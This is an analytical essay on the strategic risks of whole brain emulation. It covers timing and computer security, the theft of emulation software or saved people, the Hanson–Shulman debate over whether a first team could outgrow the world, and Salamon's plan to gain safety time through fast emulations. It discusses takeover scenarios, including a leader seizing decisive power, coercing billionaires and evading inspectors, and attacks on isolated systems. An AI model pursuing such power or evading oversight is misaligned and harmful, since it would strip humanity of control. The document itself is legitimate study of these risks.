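A rival that learned how to emulate a brain would still need a person to scan and computers to run the emulation. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) considered what would happen if attackers could steal the computers. They asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether any policy would make it safer. Their answer depends on the order in which the research proceeds and on whether attackers or defenders usually win in computer security.

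### Arriving while computers are slow

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. djbinder estimated in 2026 that all the world's AI chips together could run about 2,000 emulations, roughly the staff of a medium-sized company. A government surprised by emulation at that scale would still have time to write laws. On the price trends in the 2008 roadmap, the same spending a decade later would buy 36 to 500 times as much computing, enough for 70,000 to a million emulations.

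Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the summary of the 2019 workshop, similarly says that AI dangers are easier to deal with if people meet them while the system is still at an early, manageable stage.

As in Sandberg's model, the amount of spare computing power matters more than the date emulation arrives. Even with slow processors, though, an early arrival would leave governments fewer years to decide who may copy or delete an emulated person, and a safety-minded group fewer years to prepare its safeguards.

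### Scanning people before anyone understands the scans

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

If scanning matured years before neural modelling, laboratories might scan hundreds of volunteers and store the data. Once the modelling worked, emulations of hundreds of different people could start running at about the same time, under many owners. Sandberg notes that if scanning came last, a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

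The number of templates matters because copies of one person can easily act together. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, thinks copies will trust each other more than other people do and may coordinate as clans. Their decisions should be most alike when they split recently. A group with the only template would have such a workforce, and nobody else could hire a comparable one. If hundreds of templates had separate owners, no group could dominate just by owning one.

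Relying on one template has drawbacks for the group too. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends a thorough selection process and a first subject who is experienced in AI research and aware of the stakes. It also warns that the emulation might stop working because it no longer sees the value of the project. If every worker came from the same template, they might all stop for the same reason. An attacker who stole one copy could also try repeatedly to deceive it, restoring the saved state after each failure, until a trick worked. The same trick would probably work on the leader's copies.

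Whether more templates make the world safer therefore depends on who would otherwise have led, because they would limit a safety-minded group that hoped to use its advantage as well as a reckless one.

Hanson ranked this order worst because of the risk of a sudden breakthrough, while Eckersley and Sandberg considered how many emulations would exist at the beginning, so both could be right. The paper's two recommendations are also hard to follow together, because computers keep improving while everyone waits for the neuroscience. Following both would require a large stock of scans, followed soon by a breakthrough.

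Current costs make a large stock of scanned brains unlikely. The $4 billion plant that djbinder describes would scan one brain a year. Laboratories could preserve brains in the meantime, but a preserved brain can't be used as a template until it is scanned. Unless scanning becomes far cheaper, the first emulations will probably be copies of a handful of people, whichever technology arrives last.

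### Stealing computing time

Eckersley and Sandberg treat the ownership of CPU cycles, the small steps in which a processor works, as central. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in these cycles, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if the cycles are easy to steal.

Suppose a group has one emulated security expert and just enough computing power to run it. If other people's computers are secure, the group has to buy or rent more computing power before it can run another copy. Its workforce grows no faster than its budget, and its suppliers can see it growing. If computers are easy to break into, the expert can take over other machines and run copies there, which can then do the same.

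Running an emulation secretly on hacked computers would be hard at present. One emulation needs about 20,000 high-end AI chips, so their owner would soon notice they were in use. Hacked home computers would be a poor substitute, because the processors have to exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond to keep up with a living brain. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the emulation would run 500 times slower than a living person, and a day's thought would take more than 16 months.

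Better chips would weaken this protection. If an emulation eventually needed only 20 chips in one cabinet, a thief could hide it in a large data centre. This strengthens the case for emulation arriving early, while computing power is scarce enough to limit thieves as well as honest users.

One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm. A world where attackers always won would have trouble staying at peace. Malware could delete an emulated workforce and leave the hardware intact, so a successful attacker would gain the victim's computers. A country that expected to lose everything to the first strike would have a reason to strike first, and its neighbours might mistake its defensive preparations for an attack. Events could also move too fast for political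 leaders. Emulated planners running at five times human speed would have five weeks to work during a one-week negotiation.

Conventional weapons would still matter. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* discusses a proposal in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* that emulations might all live in a few giant cities, where a few big bombs could destroy the entire population. Backups elsewhere could preserve the people, but they would need new computers to run on.

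A contributor to the Orion's Arm thread thinks that highly competent non-human AI would make all this worse, since it would probably find hacking or enslaving an emulation relatively easy. The contributor was describing a fictional world where such AI came before emulations, which now looks likely to happen in the real world too.

### What a thief could take

A thief might want the emulation software, a saved person or the computers. By the software I mean the rules for turning a scan into a model, together with the program that runs it. These thefts would have quite different effects on a lead:

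| What the thief takes | What the thief still needs | Effect on the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emulation software | A scanned person and computers | Shortens it to the time needed for a scan, or ends it if the thief already has one |
| A saved person | The software and computers | Little, until the thief gets the software |
| Software and a saved person | Computers | Ends it once the thief can buy or steal enough computing |
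| Computing time | The software and a saved person | Gives the thief no emulation, but can stop the leader's |

The software is probably the easiest to steal, since it might fit on a memory stick. A saved person takes up 8,000 terabytes at the roadmap's level 4, which would fill more than 260 hard drives of 30 terabytes each and take about 74 days to send at ten gigabits a second. Compression would help, but stealing a saved person would still be much harder to hide than stealing the software.

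If the scan follows the modelling breakthrough, as seems likely, a rival that obtained only the leader's software would still need a year or more to scan somebody. If it also obtained a saved copy of a person, it would avoid that delay. The leader would still have its own copies, but unsafe copies could then appear anywhere with enough computing power.

A recent saved copy of a worker would be more useful to the thief than the original scan, because the worker might have spent years on the leader's project and would remember its methods and safeguards. The thief could question one copy, then restore the file and try again with a different story. A group could reduce the damage by storing its most experienced workers separately from the software and keeping secrets from copies that did not need them.

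### Whether computers can be kept secure

Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that computers running emulations can be kept secure. A common counterargument is that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to find and protect all of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists further problems for defenders: attackers are hard to deter, their attacks are hard to warn of, and they can quickly rebuild their capabilities.

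AI could help defenders find and fix security flaws, leaving fewer for attackers to use. But attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws, and will have the advantage wherever repairs are slow.

Computers may not always be deeply insecure, but anyone who recommends openness on the grounds that they are secure is betting that defenders will repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

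### Guarding one isolated system

The leader would need to secure only its own systems. Long (2017) argues that how easy attack is relative to defence in strategic cyber operations depends on the target, and discusses the intelligence an attacker needs beforehand. A group could keep its emulations in one building, disconnect them from the internet and remove every program they did not need. Most of the flaws in ordinary software would then be irrelevant. The group could also check a short emulation program much more thoroughly than Microsoft can check an operating system.

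*A Mathematical Framework for the Problem of Security for Cognition in Neurotechnology* (2024) notes that attackers can sometimes get into a computer even when it is isolated from every network. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for devices that connect to the brain, describes how attacks can combine. Someone who tampers with a part before delivery can install a hidden channel and exploit it later from nearby. An attacker can also deliberately cause hardware faults that break down the barriers between programs, or use a stolen password to help forge the checks that are supposed to reveal tampered parts.

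A system with 20,000 chips is also not very small. Throughout its lead, the group would have to buy chips from outside, replace the ones that failed, and give technicians access to the building. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists among the features of cyber conflict that successful defence does not discourage attackers, so attacks would continue even if the leader repelled the early ones.

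Isolation would protect a saved person much better than it would protect the software. Even a hidden channel carrying a million bits a second would take about 2,000 years to send the 8,000 terabytes of a saved person, but it would send a one-megabyte file of cell rules in eight seconds. A leader should therefore expect the software to leak eventually and give its strongest protection to the people it has scanned.

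Attackers could also alter the emulations in place. *A Mathematical Framework for the Problem of Security for Cognition in Neurotechnology* considers an attacker who evades checks on individuals by making small changes to many people with brain-computer interfaces instead of a large change to one. A group that compared each emulation with its template separately could miss the same kind of tampering, so it would need to look for small shifts shared by many copies.

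### Open research or one guarded leader

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that open emulation technology would be safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, they think openness may be more dangerous. They lean towards thinking that the computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software.

Openness would prevent one group from gaining power just because it finished first. Several countries and companies could run emulations, and each could resist the others. Outside scientists could check whether a copy really kept its template's values, and security researchers could look for holes in the software before criminals used them. If a project were secret, everyone else would have to trust that its leaders were careful, competent and still in charge. The secret might also leak, giving the technology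 to the rivals with the best spies but not to independent critics or poorer countries. If everyone expected to share the results, developers would also have less reason to cut corners to win.

The argument for one guarded leader begins with the fact that a group can publish a secret method later, after testing its safeguards, but cannot take it back once others have downloaded it. One careless user among many could also cause serious harm. If each group had a 2% chance of releasing unsafe copies, and the risks were independent, fifty groups would have a 64% chance of at least one release. A leader with no close rival could stop when a test went badly, while each of fifty competitors would worry that the others would overtake it if it stopped. The leader might also use the time to work on safe AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which draws on joint work with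 Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation is not a stable resting point but may help people build safe AI.

Supporters of openness can reply that the 64% and the 2% refer to disasters of different sizes. If many groups have emulations, the others can respond to one group's unsafe copies, but if the only leader fails or turns out to have bad intentions, nobody may be strong enough to respond. That reply depends on computers being secure, since a few unsafe copies would soon become many if they could seize everybody else's machines.

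Very poor computer security does not automatically favour a secretive leader, because attackers who can break into every system can also break into the leader's. The case for secrecy is strongest when most of the world's computers are vulnerable but the leader's are unusually well protected. An isolated group might maintain that protection for a few years, especially for the emulated people it has saved, but it would be much less likely to keep the software to itself for decades.

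High computing costs could make openness look safer than it is. Someone who downloaded a complete emulation today would need thousands of chips to run it, but they would still have the file when the price of computing had fallen a thousandfold. As long as it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will win, a group with a working human emulation should keep the software and saved people private at first, let outside inspectors examine them, and set conditions for releasing the software later. This would be safer than immediate publication only if the inspectors could report problems without the group's permission. The group would also have to avoid selling emulated labour that runs on customers' machines, because the files there would be outside the building's security.

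## Hanson and Shulman on whether the first team keeps its lead

A group that kept its emulations private while it tested safeguards would need to know how long it had before rivals caught up. Hanson and Shulman argued about this in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. This was part of a longer debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, over whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected that the first team to emulate a person would be about a year ahead and would get very rich without taking over. Shulman thought its rivals might never catch up.

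### A race with many teams

Hanson's scenario begins with what an emulation would be worth to investors. One that costs more to run than any worker it could replace has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson therefore thought society might gain from a project with a 1% chance of success even if it cost a trillion dollars, but he doubted that anyone with that much money would believe in the promised payoff. He expected dozens of groups to try once a 1% chance cost less than a billion dollars.

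Each group would make its model as accurate as it could afford, hoping for an emulation that people could talk to. Most would run out of money within a decade, and their failures would show the others what not to try. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson thought its lead could hardly be much more than a year. He could think of few ways to emulate a brain, so few rivals would have to start again with a new method, and news of the success would bring enormous investment to the group's rivals.

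The winner would next need to reduce the computing power its emulation uses. Hanson imagined engineers trying huge numbers of shortcuts and checking that the emulated person stayed sane. He expected them to cut the requirement easily by several orders of magnitude, because the first emulation would probably contain more detail than it needed. After that, progress would depend on thousands of small improvements. In the 2008 roadmap, level 4 needs a ten-thousandth of the processing of level 5, which gives an idea of the possible reduction.

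A team would start selling emulated workers once they cost well under the wages of some profession in which some people were willing to be scanned. Sales would increase the risk of leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept emulated workers, which would give rivals more time to catch up. The first sane emulation, the first one sold and the first really cheap one might come from different teams.

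Hanson argued from history that leads tend to be small when ideas can spread. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, correctly predicted that people could use computer tools to build better ones, but this did not make his own team dominant. Humans gained a vast lead over other animals because other animals could not copy human inventions. The first farmers and factory owners had much smaller leads, since others could copy them. Hanson thought that, without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, one country might at most dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

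### Shulman's emulated engineers

Shulman's reply, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), starts from the moment when Hanson's leading team can sell emulated workers at a profit. At that point, the team can also use emulations for its own research. An extra copy of the project's best engineer would cost less than an extra employee and would already know the design. The team could have one copy learn a new subject at high speed, then duplicate it. Computing power would replace skilled people as the limit on progress.

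If 5,000 people had worked for ten years to reach this point, a million emulated researchers working at human speed could match those 50,000 researcher-years in 18 days. Shulman thought a national government could run many millions of these emulations immediately by handing over a large share of the country's server farms.

That depends on emulations being cheap. By djbinder's estimate, all the world's AI chips in 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, which would need 25 years to do 50,000 researcher-years of work. One emulation would cost about $350 million a year in rented chips, a thousand times the salary of an engineer earning $350,000. If emulation worked today, the first team would have no reason to replace its staff with copies, and the process Shulman described could not begin until costs fell substantially.

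Shulman described the process with three quantities. The stock of research, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent improving emulation. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing power the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much research the team has done:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

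More research reduces the computing power each emulation needs, so the same computers can run more researchers, who then do more research. Shulman did not specify how e depends on s, but he pointed out that steady doubling requires a particular relationship between them. If research yielded much less than that, progress would slow almost to a stop. With ten times the hardware, progress would accelerate explosively. A commenter asked if someone could explain this with equations.

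### What a one-year lead is worth

The following extension of the model is not Shulman's. Suppose that efficiency is a simple power of the stock of research:

e(s) = c · sᵃ

Here c is a constant and a measures how strongly research pays off. At a = 1, doubling the stock of research doubles the number of researchers that each computer can run. At a = 0.5, doubling the stock raises that number by only 41%. If a team starts with a stock of s₀, then after t years:

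- If a is below 1, s¹⁻ᵃ = s₀¹⁻ᵃ + (1 − a)hct, so growth gradually slows in percentage terms.
- If a is exactly 1, s = s₀ · exp(hct), so the stock keeps doubling at a steady rate.
- If a is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and s passes every limit at t = s₀¹⁻ᵃ / ((a − 1)hc).

Now give two teams the same hardware and the same starting stock, and let one start a year later. The follower repeats the leader's progress and always stays exactly one year behind. The importance of that year depends on how much a team can achieve in it. With s₀ set to 1 and hc to 0.7 a year, the leader's stock of research compares with the follower's like this:

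| Value of a | When the follower starts | One year later | Four years later | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | Ratio tends to 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | Ratio stays at 2.0 |
| 1.25 | 2.2 times | 2.6 times | 33 times | Ratio passes every limit within five years |

At a = 1, a team with a one-year lead has exp(hc) times the follower's stock of research. With hc at 0.7 a year, research doubles about once a year, so the leader has about twice the follower's stock. If both teams have ten times the hardware, research doubles every five weeks and the ratio rises to exp(7), or about 1,100. A computing overhang can therefore make the ratio from a one-year lead hundreds of times larger, even if the follower has just as many computers.

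Extra hardware also matters if a is below 1. With a = 0.5 and ten times the hardware, the leader has 20 times the follower's stock when the follower starts and about three times as much a year later. The ratio falls towards 1, but the leader might do something irreversible in the meantime.

No real project can grow without limit, and Hanson expected savings to become much harder to find after the first few orders of magnitude. Suppose a = 1, both teams have the larger amount of hardware, and an emulation can never become more than 10,000 times as efficient as the first one. The leader would reach that ceiling after about 16 months, and the follower would catch up a year later. Until then, the leader could run up to 1,100 times as many researchers as the follower on the same hardware. Shulman could therefore be right that a lead could be overwhelming for a year or so, even if Hanson is right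 that no lead lasts.

### How strongly research might pay off

Nobody has measured the value of a for emulation, because nobody has an emulation to improve. The closest evidence comes from research on a similar feedback loop in AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes a case in which making AI cheaper to run lets developers run proportionally more automated researchers, as cheaper emulations do in Shulman's model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress accelerates if the returns to cumulative research exceed 1, the same threshold as a = 1.

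*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect economic growth, uses earlier estimates of about 1.25 for the returns to software research in areas such as computer vision and computer chess. The last row of the table shows what that value would mean for emulation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the same line of research and finds the evidence for such high returns inconclusive.

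The returns may well be lower for emulation. AI developers can change a program however they like as long as it still does its job, while an emulation team also has to preserve the person. Yudkowsky was surprised that Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude from people who might not understand the brain they were copying. He added that any technique powerful enough to make emulations a thousand times cheaper without driving them insane could probably also make them smarter. If so, counting researchers would lead us to underestimate the leader's advantage. Hanson replied that he was comparing later emulations with a first emulation that probably contained far too much detail.

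Shulman's model also assumes that research needs only researchers, although a real project would need computers for experiments too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this problem for AI. If extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of computing power, a software explosion requires returns so high that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause one.

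Some experiments on emulations would also take a long time. To learn whether a version that needs less computing power stays sane for a year of its own experience, a team has to run it for that whole year. At five times human speed, this takes more than ten weeks, however many researchers the team has. The team could test many shortcuts at once, but it could not build on one until it knew it was safe. Such tests would make it hard for research to double every five weeks, so a leader that cared about safety would probably progress more slowly than a reckless one.

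### Whether rivals could buy their way back

Hanson told Shulman that the argument rested on a basic economic confusion. Selling emulations might make the leader wealthy, he said, but anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky answered that whoever had the cheapest emulations could do the cheapest research. Hanson replied that using your own emulations has an opportunity cost, which is whatever you could have earned by renting them out.

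Suppose an emulated engineer costs $50,000 a year to run and a customer would pay $200,000. If the team keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up $200,000, which is what a rival would pay for the same help. Hanson added that if buying from yourself were a big advantage, companies would form large cooperatives to get it, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

Hanson's calculation works if the leader sells to rivals and can sell one more engineer without lowering its price. A team with no competitors may have to lower its price to sell more. Suppose it has 1,000 customers paying $200,000 each and has to cut everyone's price by $100 to win one more. The extra sale would bring in only about $100,000, so using that engineer itself costs the team about $100,000, while a rival has to pay about $200,000. If the leader refuses to sell to rivals, they cannot hire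 emulated engineers at any price.

Shulman thought that even a company interested only in money could earn more at first by keeping the method secret and improving it than by selling the technology. Legal protection for inventions is unreliable, so a company that sold the technology would lose sole control of it. Competitors would then enter the market and prices would collapse.

James Miller, an economist who took part in the debate, objected that investors would fully fund a second company if it could expect a long-run profit, so the leader's larger income would be no advantage. Shulman answered that lenders must expect to be repaid. A company that used a loan to make itself overwhelmingly powerful could promise enormous interest, but no court could force it to pay. Asking for the money could also alert the company's own government.

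Shulman's equation gives Miller's objection more force than either of them noted. Rearranging it gives:

∫ ds / e(s) = ∫ h dt

The left side depends only on how much research a team has accumulated, and the right side is the total machine-years of hardware it has used. A follower therefore catches up when it has used as many machine-years as the leader, whatever the value of a, unless a is above 1 and the leader has already reached the point where growth exceeds any limit. A follower that started a year late would catch up one year after starting if it had twice the leader's hardware, or ten years after starting if it had 10% more.

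Rivals could also pool their computers and results. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a similar point about national economies. If growth keeps accelerating, the largest economy pulls away from each of the others, but a country with a quarter of world output would fall behind if the other countries traded freely with one another.

To keep its lead for long, the first emulation team would therefore need to hold a large share of the world's computing power or stop rivals from getting it. Shulman imagined the leader buying up much of the existing hardware in several countries, but such a large purchase would be hard to hide.

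### Selling work without selling files

The leader also needs a way to earn money without giving customers copies of its emulations. Shulman proposed selling the emulations' work. Fast emulations could write books, music and computer games, which an ordinary company could sell online without revealing who had made them. Emulations could also serve customers by telephone from the team's building. The emulation files would never leave the building, and the team could use the profits to rent more hardware.

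Shulman also thought that an unscrupulous team might make secret deals with a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms. It could demonstrate its technology by writing a complex, original text on any subject moments after the request. It could then persuade them, promise them enormous rewards, or blackmail and threaten them. The demonstration would no longer impress anyone, because chatbots can now produce such texts. Cheap AI writing, images and code would also compete with the products that Shulman expected to fund the project.

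Customers can learn from a service without seeing the program behind it, as a 2026 dispute over AI shows. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models by training their own models on the outputs, a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry defends distillation as common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

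A rival that hired an emulated programmer could similarly save all of the programmer's work and train an AI to imitate it. The AI might acquire some of the programmer's skill, but the rival would not learn from it how to emulate a brain. The leader would face a much greater risk if it let customers ask its emulated researchers about their own field.

The growth model can give a rough idea of how much leaks matter. Suppose that a = 1 and that the follower learns a fraction d of the difference between the two teams' knowledge each year. If R is the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's, then:

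dR/dt = −d · R(R − 1)

With d at one fifth, a leader with twice the follower's knowledge would still have 1.7 times as much a year later. A 1,100-fold lead would shrink to about 5.5-fold over the same year, because even a small part of what the leader knows is far more than the follower could have discovered alone. If a is above 1, leaks of this kind delay the leader's escape but don't prevent it. Real leaks would be less regular, and one stolen file could reveal almost everything at once.

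Forethought similarly concludes that a country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought doubts that competing companies would cooperate, because each could earn more by selling to foreign customers.

Shulman gave examples of organisations that had kept technical secrets for months or longer, including Google and the hedge fund Renaissance. The Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but it was better at keeping them from Nazi Germany. Shulman concluded that an organisation keeps secrets best when its members believe in its aims. Hanson replied that he had never said secrets always leak, only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees.

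### Whether the copies would stay loyal

A leading team could choose people who shared an ideology and had useful skills, then copy them. Shulman thought this would turn a few experts into millions of workers with the same aims, at least at the start. The copies would be easier to trust with secrets than ordinary employees.

Hanson expected companies to choose people to emulate for their earning power and their ability to stay sane once emulated, which would not select for exceptional loyalty. He pointed out that twins fight and that people who share an ideology split into factions. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson later added that strict loyalty could slow down research. If a team keeps replacing its workers with fresh copies of the same saved state, it loses what they learned. If it lets them specialise, they change in different ways, and nobody may be able to merge their skills back into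 one mind.

Shulman responded to Hanson's early objections by asking whether Hanson's peaceful economy also depended on loyal emulations. Hanson expected emulations to compete until most earned barely enough to pay for their computing. If a data centre ran millions of copies of one programmer and a better-trained person made them all unprofitable, the owner would evict them and they would cease to exist. Shulman argued that if emulations accepted this, they would have to be obedient enough for an aggressive leader to build an army of them, and that if they resisted, investors could not count on keeping their property.

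Hanson later answered that each emulation could agree before its creation to end when it could no longer cover its costs. Employers would choose people who could accept such a deal, and accepting it would require much less than complete devotion to a group. Hanson is probably right that someone could accept a contract without being willing to fight for the other party. But Shulman still identifies a real weakness in expecting millions of people to die without resisting for the sake of property law.

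A small leading group might only need to rely on a few thousand copies to keep a secret for a year, so it would not need to settle this question for a whole civilisation.

### When governments step in

Shulman expected that once a company's government understood what the company had, officials would use national security law to seize the emulation technology and then provide the hardware for a much larger project. Cheap emulations would put nearly everyone out of work and upset the military balance, and he thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than knowingly leave such a technology to an uncontrolled company. Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while companies and countries would adopt emulation, like any cheaper technology, because they profit from it.

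Miller expected governments to notice even earlier. In *Billion Dollar Bots* (2008), he described a group that rents its computers. With $300 million, it could use about $3 billion worth of hardware for 1,000 hours, enough to prove that its emulation worked. The emulation might run at a tenth of human speed, so it would complete only about four days of thought in that time. On the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour for the necessary chips, the same demonstration would cost $40 million, assuming somebody had already produced the scan and the neural model.

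Nobody could make money from an emulation like that, but Miller thought rich individuals and companies would pay for the prestige. Everyone would then expect prices to fall until emulations transformed society. Governments would have years of warning, and Miller thought they might spend trillions of dollars trying to reach that point first.

Miller worried that the United States and China would end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Both militaries would like more time to make emulations safe, but both would take large risks to avoid coming second. Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China would not race and the American military could go slowly. He thought this unlikely because China's economy was growing so fast.

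On this view, a lead gives a group time to work on safety only if it is large enough to discourage rivals. A narrow lead could make the race more dangerous, because the leader would be afraid to slow down and the follower would still hope to win.

Hanson objected that Miller and Shulman were assuming everyone would behave as if in a total war. In *Total Tech Wars* (2008), he argued that such assumptions can be self-fulfilling. If one powerful country believes its rivals will use emulation to crush it, it has a reason to act first, and its rivals then have a reason to fear it. Most companies that win with a new product spend their profits without attacking anybody. He also thought governments tend to exaggerate the benefits of being first, and pointed to many wasteful projects they had justified as races.

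Shulman did not think war was inevitable, and said that treaties backed by inspections would be better than trusting the leading developer's motives. Still, government seizure is a serious problem for a safety-minded group. The lead would continue, but the government might replace the people who had intended to use it carefully, or tell them to work faster.

### What each forecast depends on

Hanson's argument holds only if rivals obtain the leader's knowledge, or the leader runs out of easy improvements, before its advantage becomes decisive. The leader must also prefer trade to conquest while it is ahead. Shulman's argument holds only if the first team can afford enough computing power for a very large workforce, keep its methods secret while that workforce improves them, and retain its workers' loyalty. The team must also avoid seizure by a government or be part of that government. Shulman's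 argument does not require returns above a = 1, because a temporary lead could be enough to take control.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study of AI from the research organisation RAND, supports the idea that both outcomes are possible. Sytsma models a leading and a following economy and simulates thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, copying and slow investment erode the early lead. In others, the leader's profits and experience help it improve faster until the follower can no longer compete. This can happen even without AI that improves itself, because profits alone can pay for ever more hardware. Sytsma also finds that followers achieve much more by acting while the gap is small. The model assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, so it is of little use for assessing the leaders that people should worry about most.

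Some of the disagreement may be about timing. In a comment on *singletons rule ok*, Miller suggested that Hanson was describing the years just after the first emulations, while Yudkowsky was describing a world in which superhuman intelligence already existed. If many years separated the two periods, emulation could begin with an ordinary competitive market and one group could still gain control later.

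The order in which the technologies arrive probably matters more. Hanson conceded in *Total Tech Wars* that if one group made the last breakthrough in neural modelling when computers were already cheap, it could suddenly become enormously wealthy. Neural modelling now looks more likely than computing power to be the bottleneck, so Hanson's exception may describe what happens better than his original scenario.

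Even then, if rivals learned of the method while the discoverers were still scanning a person, the discoverers could lose most of their lead before the first emulated engineer started work.

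## Salamon and Shulman's plan to turn a lead into time for safety work

Salamon proposed, in a talk that drew on joint work with Shulman, that even a short lead might give a group enough time for safety work if it had emulated researchers running far above human speed. The group could do centuries of safety work while its rivals were still a few years behind, and could then have safeguards ready before anyone built more powerful AI.

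Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could design AI faster than biological ones can, so they would lead either to more powerful AI or to a permanent halt in research. In her scheme, the eventual outcome is totalitarian rule, extinction, or a rapid growth of machine intelligence that people may or may not control. She thought emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

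Salamon gives her reasons most compactly in her 2011 abstract. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a group could decide in advance whom to scan and what incentives the emulated workers should have. Many fast copies could monitor later, less human-like AI systems. Emulated researchers would also have more time to think for each unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over experiments with huge machines.

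Computers would seem 1,000 times slower to a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed. A month-long training run would last 83 years for that researcher, who would have good reason to work out beforehand what the system was going to do. In the talk, Salamon cited Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. That drop would stop for emulations, because they would speed up along with their computers.

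### From four years to 4,000

Salamon used the nuclear arms race as an example, saying that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a bomb. If a group had the same lead in emulation and could run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, it would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures.

The multiplication holds only if computing power is plentiful, the emulations run at full speed from the first day, and no rival catches up before the four years are over. Present hardware falls far short of the first condition. One emulation at human speed needs about 20,000 chips, so running it a thousand times faster would take 20 million, half of djbinder's estimate of the world's stock, even if the number of chips needed rises only in proportion to speed. At about five times human speed, which djbinder considers the practical limit, four calendar years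 would give an emulation about 20 years of subjective time.

Running more copies is a partial substitute for running them faster. A thousand emulations at human speed would also do 4,000 researcher-years of work in four calendar years, but in parallel. None could follow an idea for longer than four years, and work that has to happen in sequence would go no faster.

A group would also need time to reach full speed. Suppose its engineers start at five times human speed and increase it by a constant percentage each month, reaching 1,000 times at the end of the fourth year. Each engineer would then do about 750 years of thinking, about 550 of them in the final year. If a leak ended the lead a year early, the group would lose nearly three-quarters of its thinking time.

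### Work that stays at ordinary speed

Some of the work would not speed up at all. Let f be the share of a project that has to happen at ordinary speed, and k the factor by which emulation speeds up the rest. The project then takes f + (1−f)/k of its original time, so the overall gain is

1 / (f + (1−f)/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If f is 5% and k is 1,000, the gain is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or just under 20, and four years become about 78. Faster emulations would barely help, because even infinite speed would give only 80 years. The table shows how much work a four-year lead would hold, measured in years at ordinary speed:

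| Share of work at ordinary speed | Emulations at 5 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 19 | 201 | 364 |
| 5% | 17 | 67 | 78.5 |
| 20% | 11 | 19 | 20 |

The slow part would include making new chips, negotiating with governments, and letting biological people check the results. It would also include most experiments on AI systems, because running the emulations faster doesn't speed up the computers those experiments use. The slow computers that Salamon counted as an advantage therefore also limit the gain.

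A group could keep its researchers busy with theory while they waited for results. But they would then do an enormous amount of thinking for each new piece of evidence, and could build on a mistaken theory for centuries of their time before anyone tested it. The plan works best if making AI safe is mostly a mathematical problem. If it takes repeated trials on real systems, the share in the left-hand column could easily be 20% or more.

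Seventy-eight years would still be a great deal to get out of four. AI has been a research field only since 1956.

### What happened to the American lead

Salamon's figure for the nuclear lead is accurate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the American test in 1945, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The events of those months are less encouraging for her plan.

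OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy, estimates that espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. Without it, the American lead might have lasted five to five and a half years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, passed on detailed design information, and the device the Soviet Union tested was virtually identical to the first American one. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, confirmed and added to what Fuchs supplied. Fuchs, Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all spied at Los Alamos without knowing about one another.

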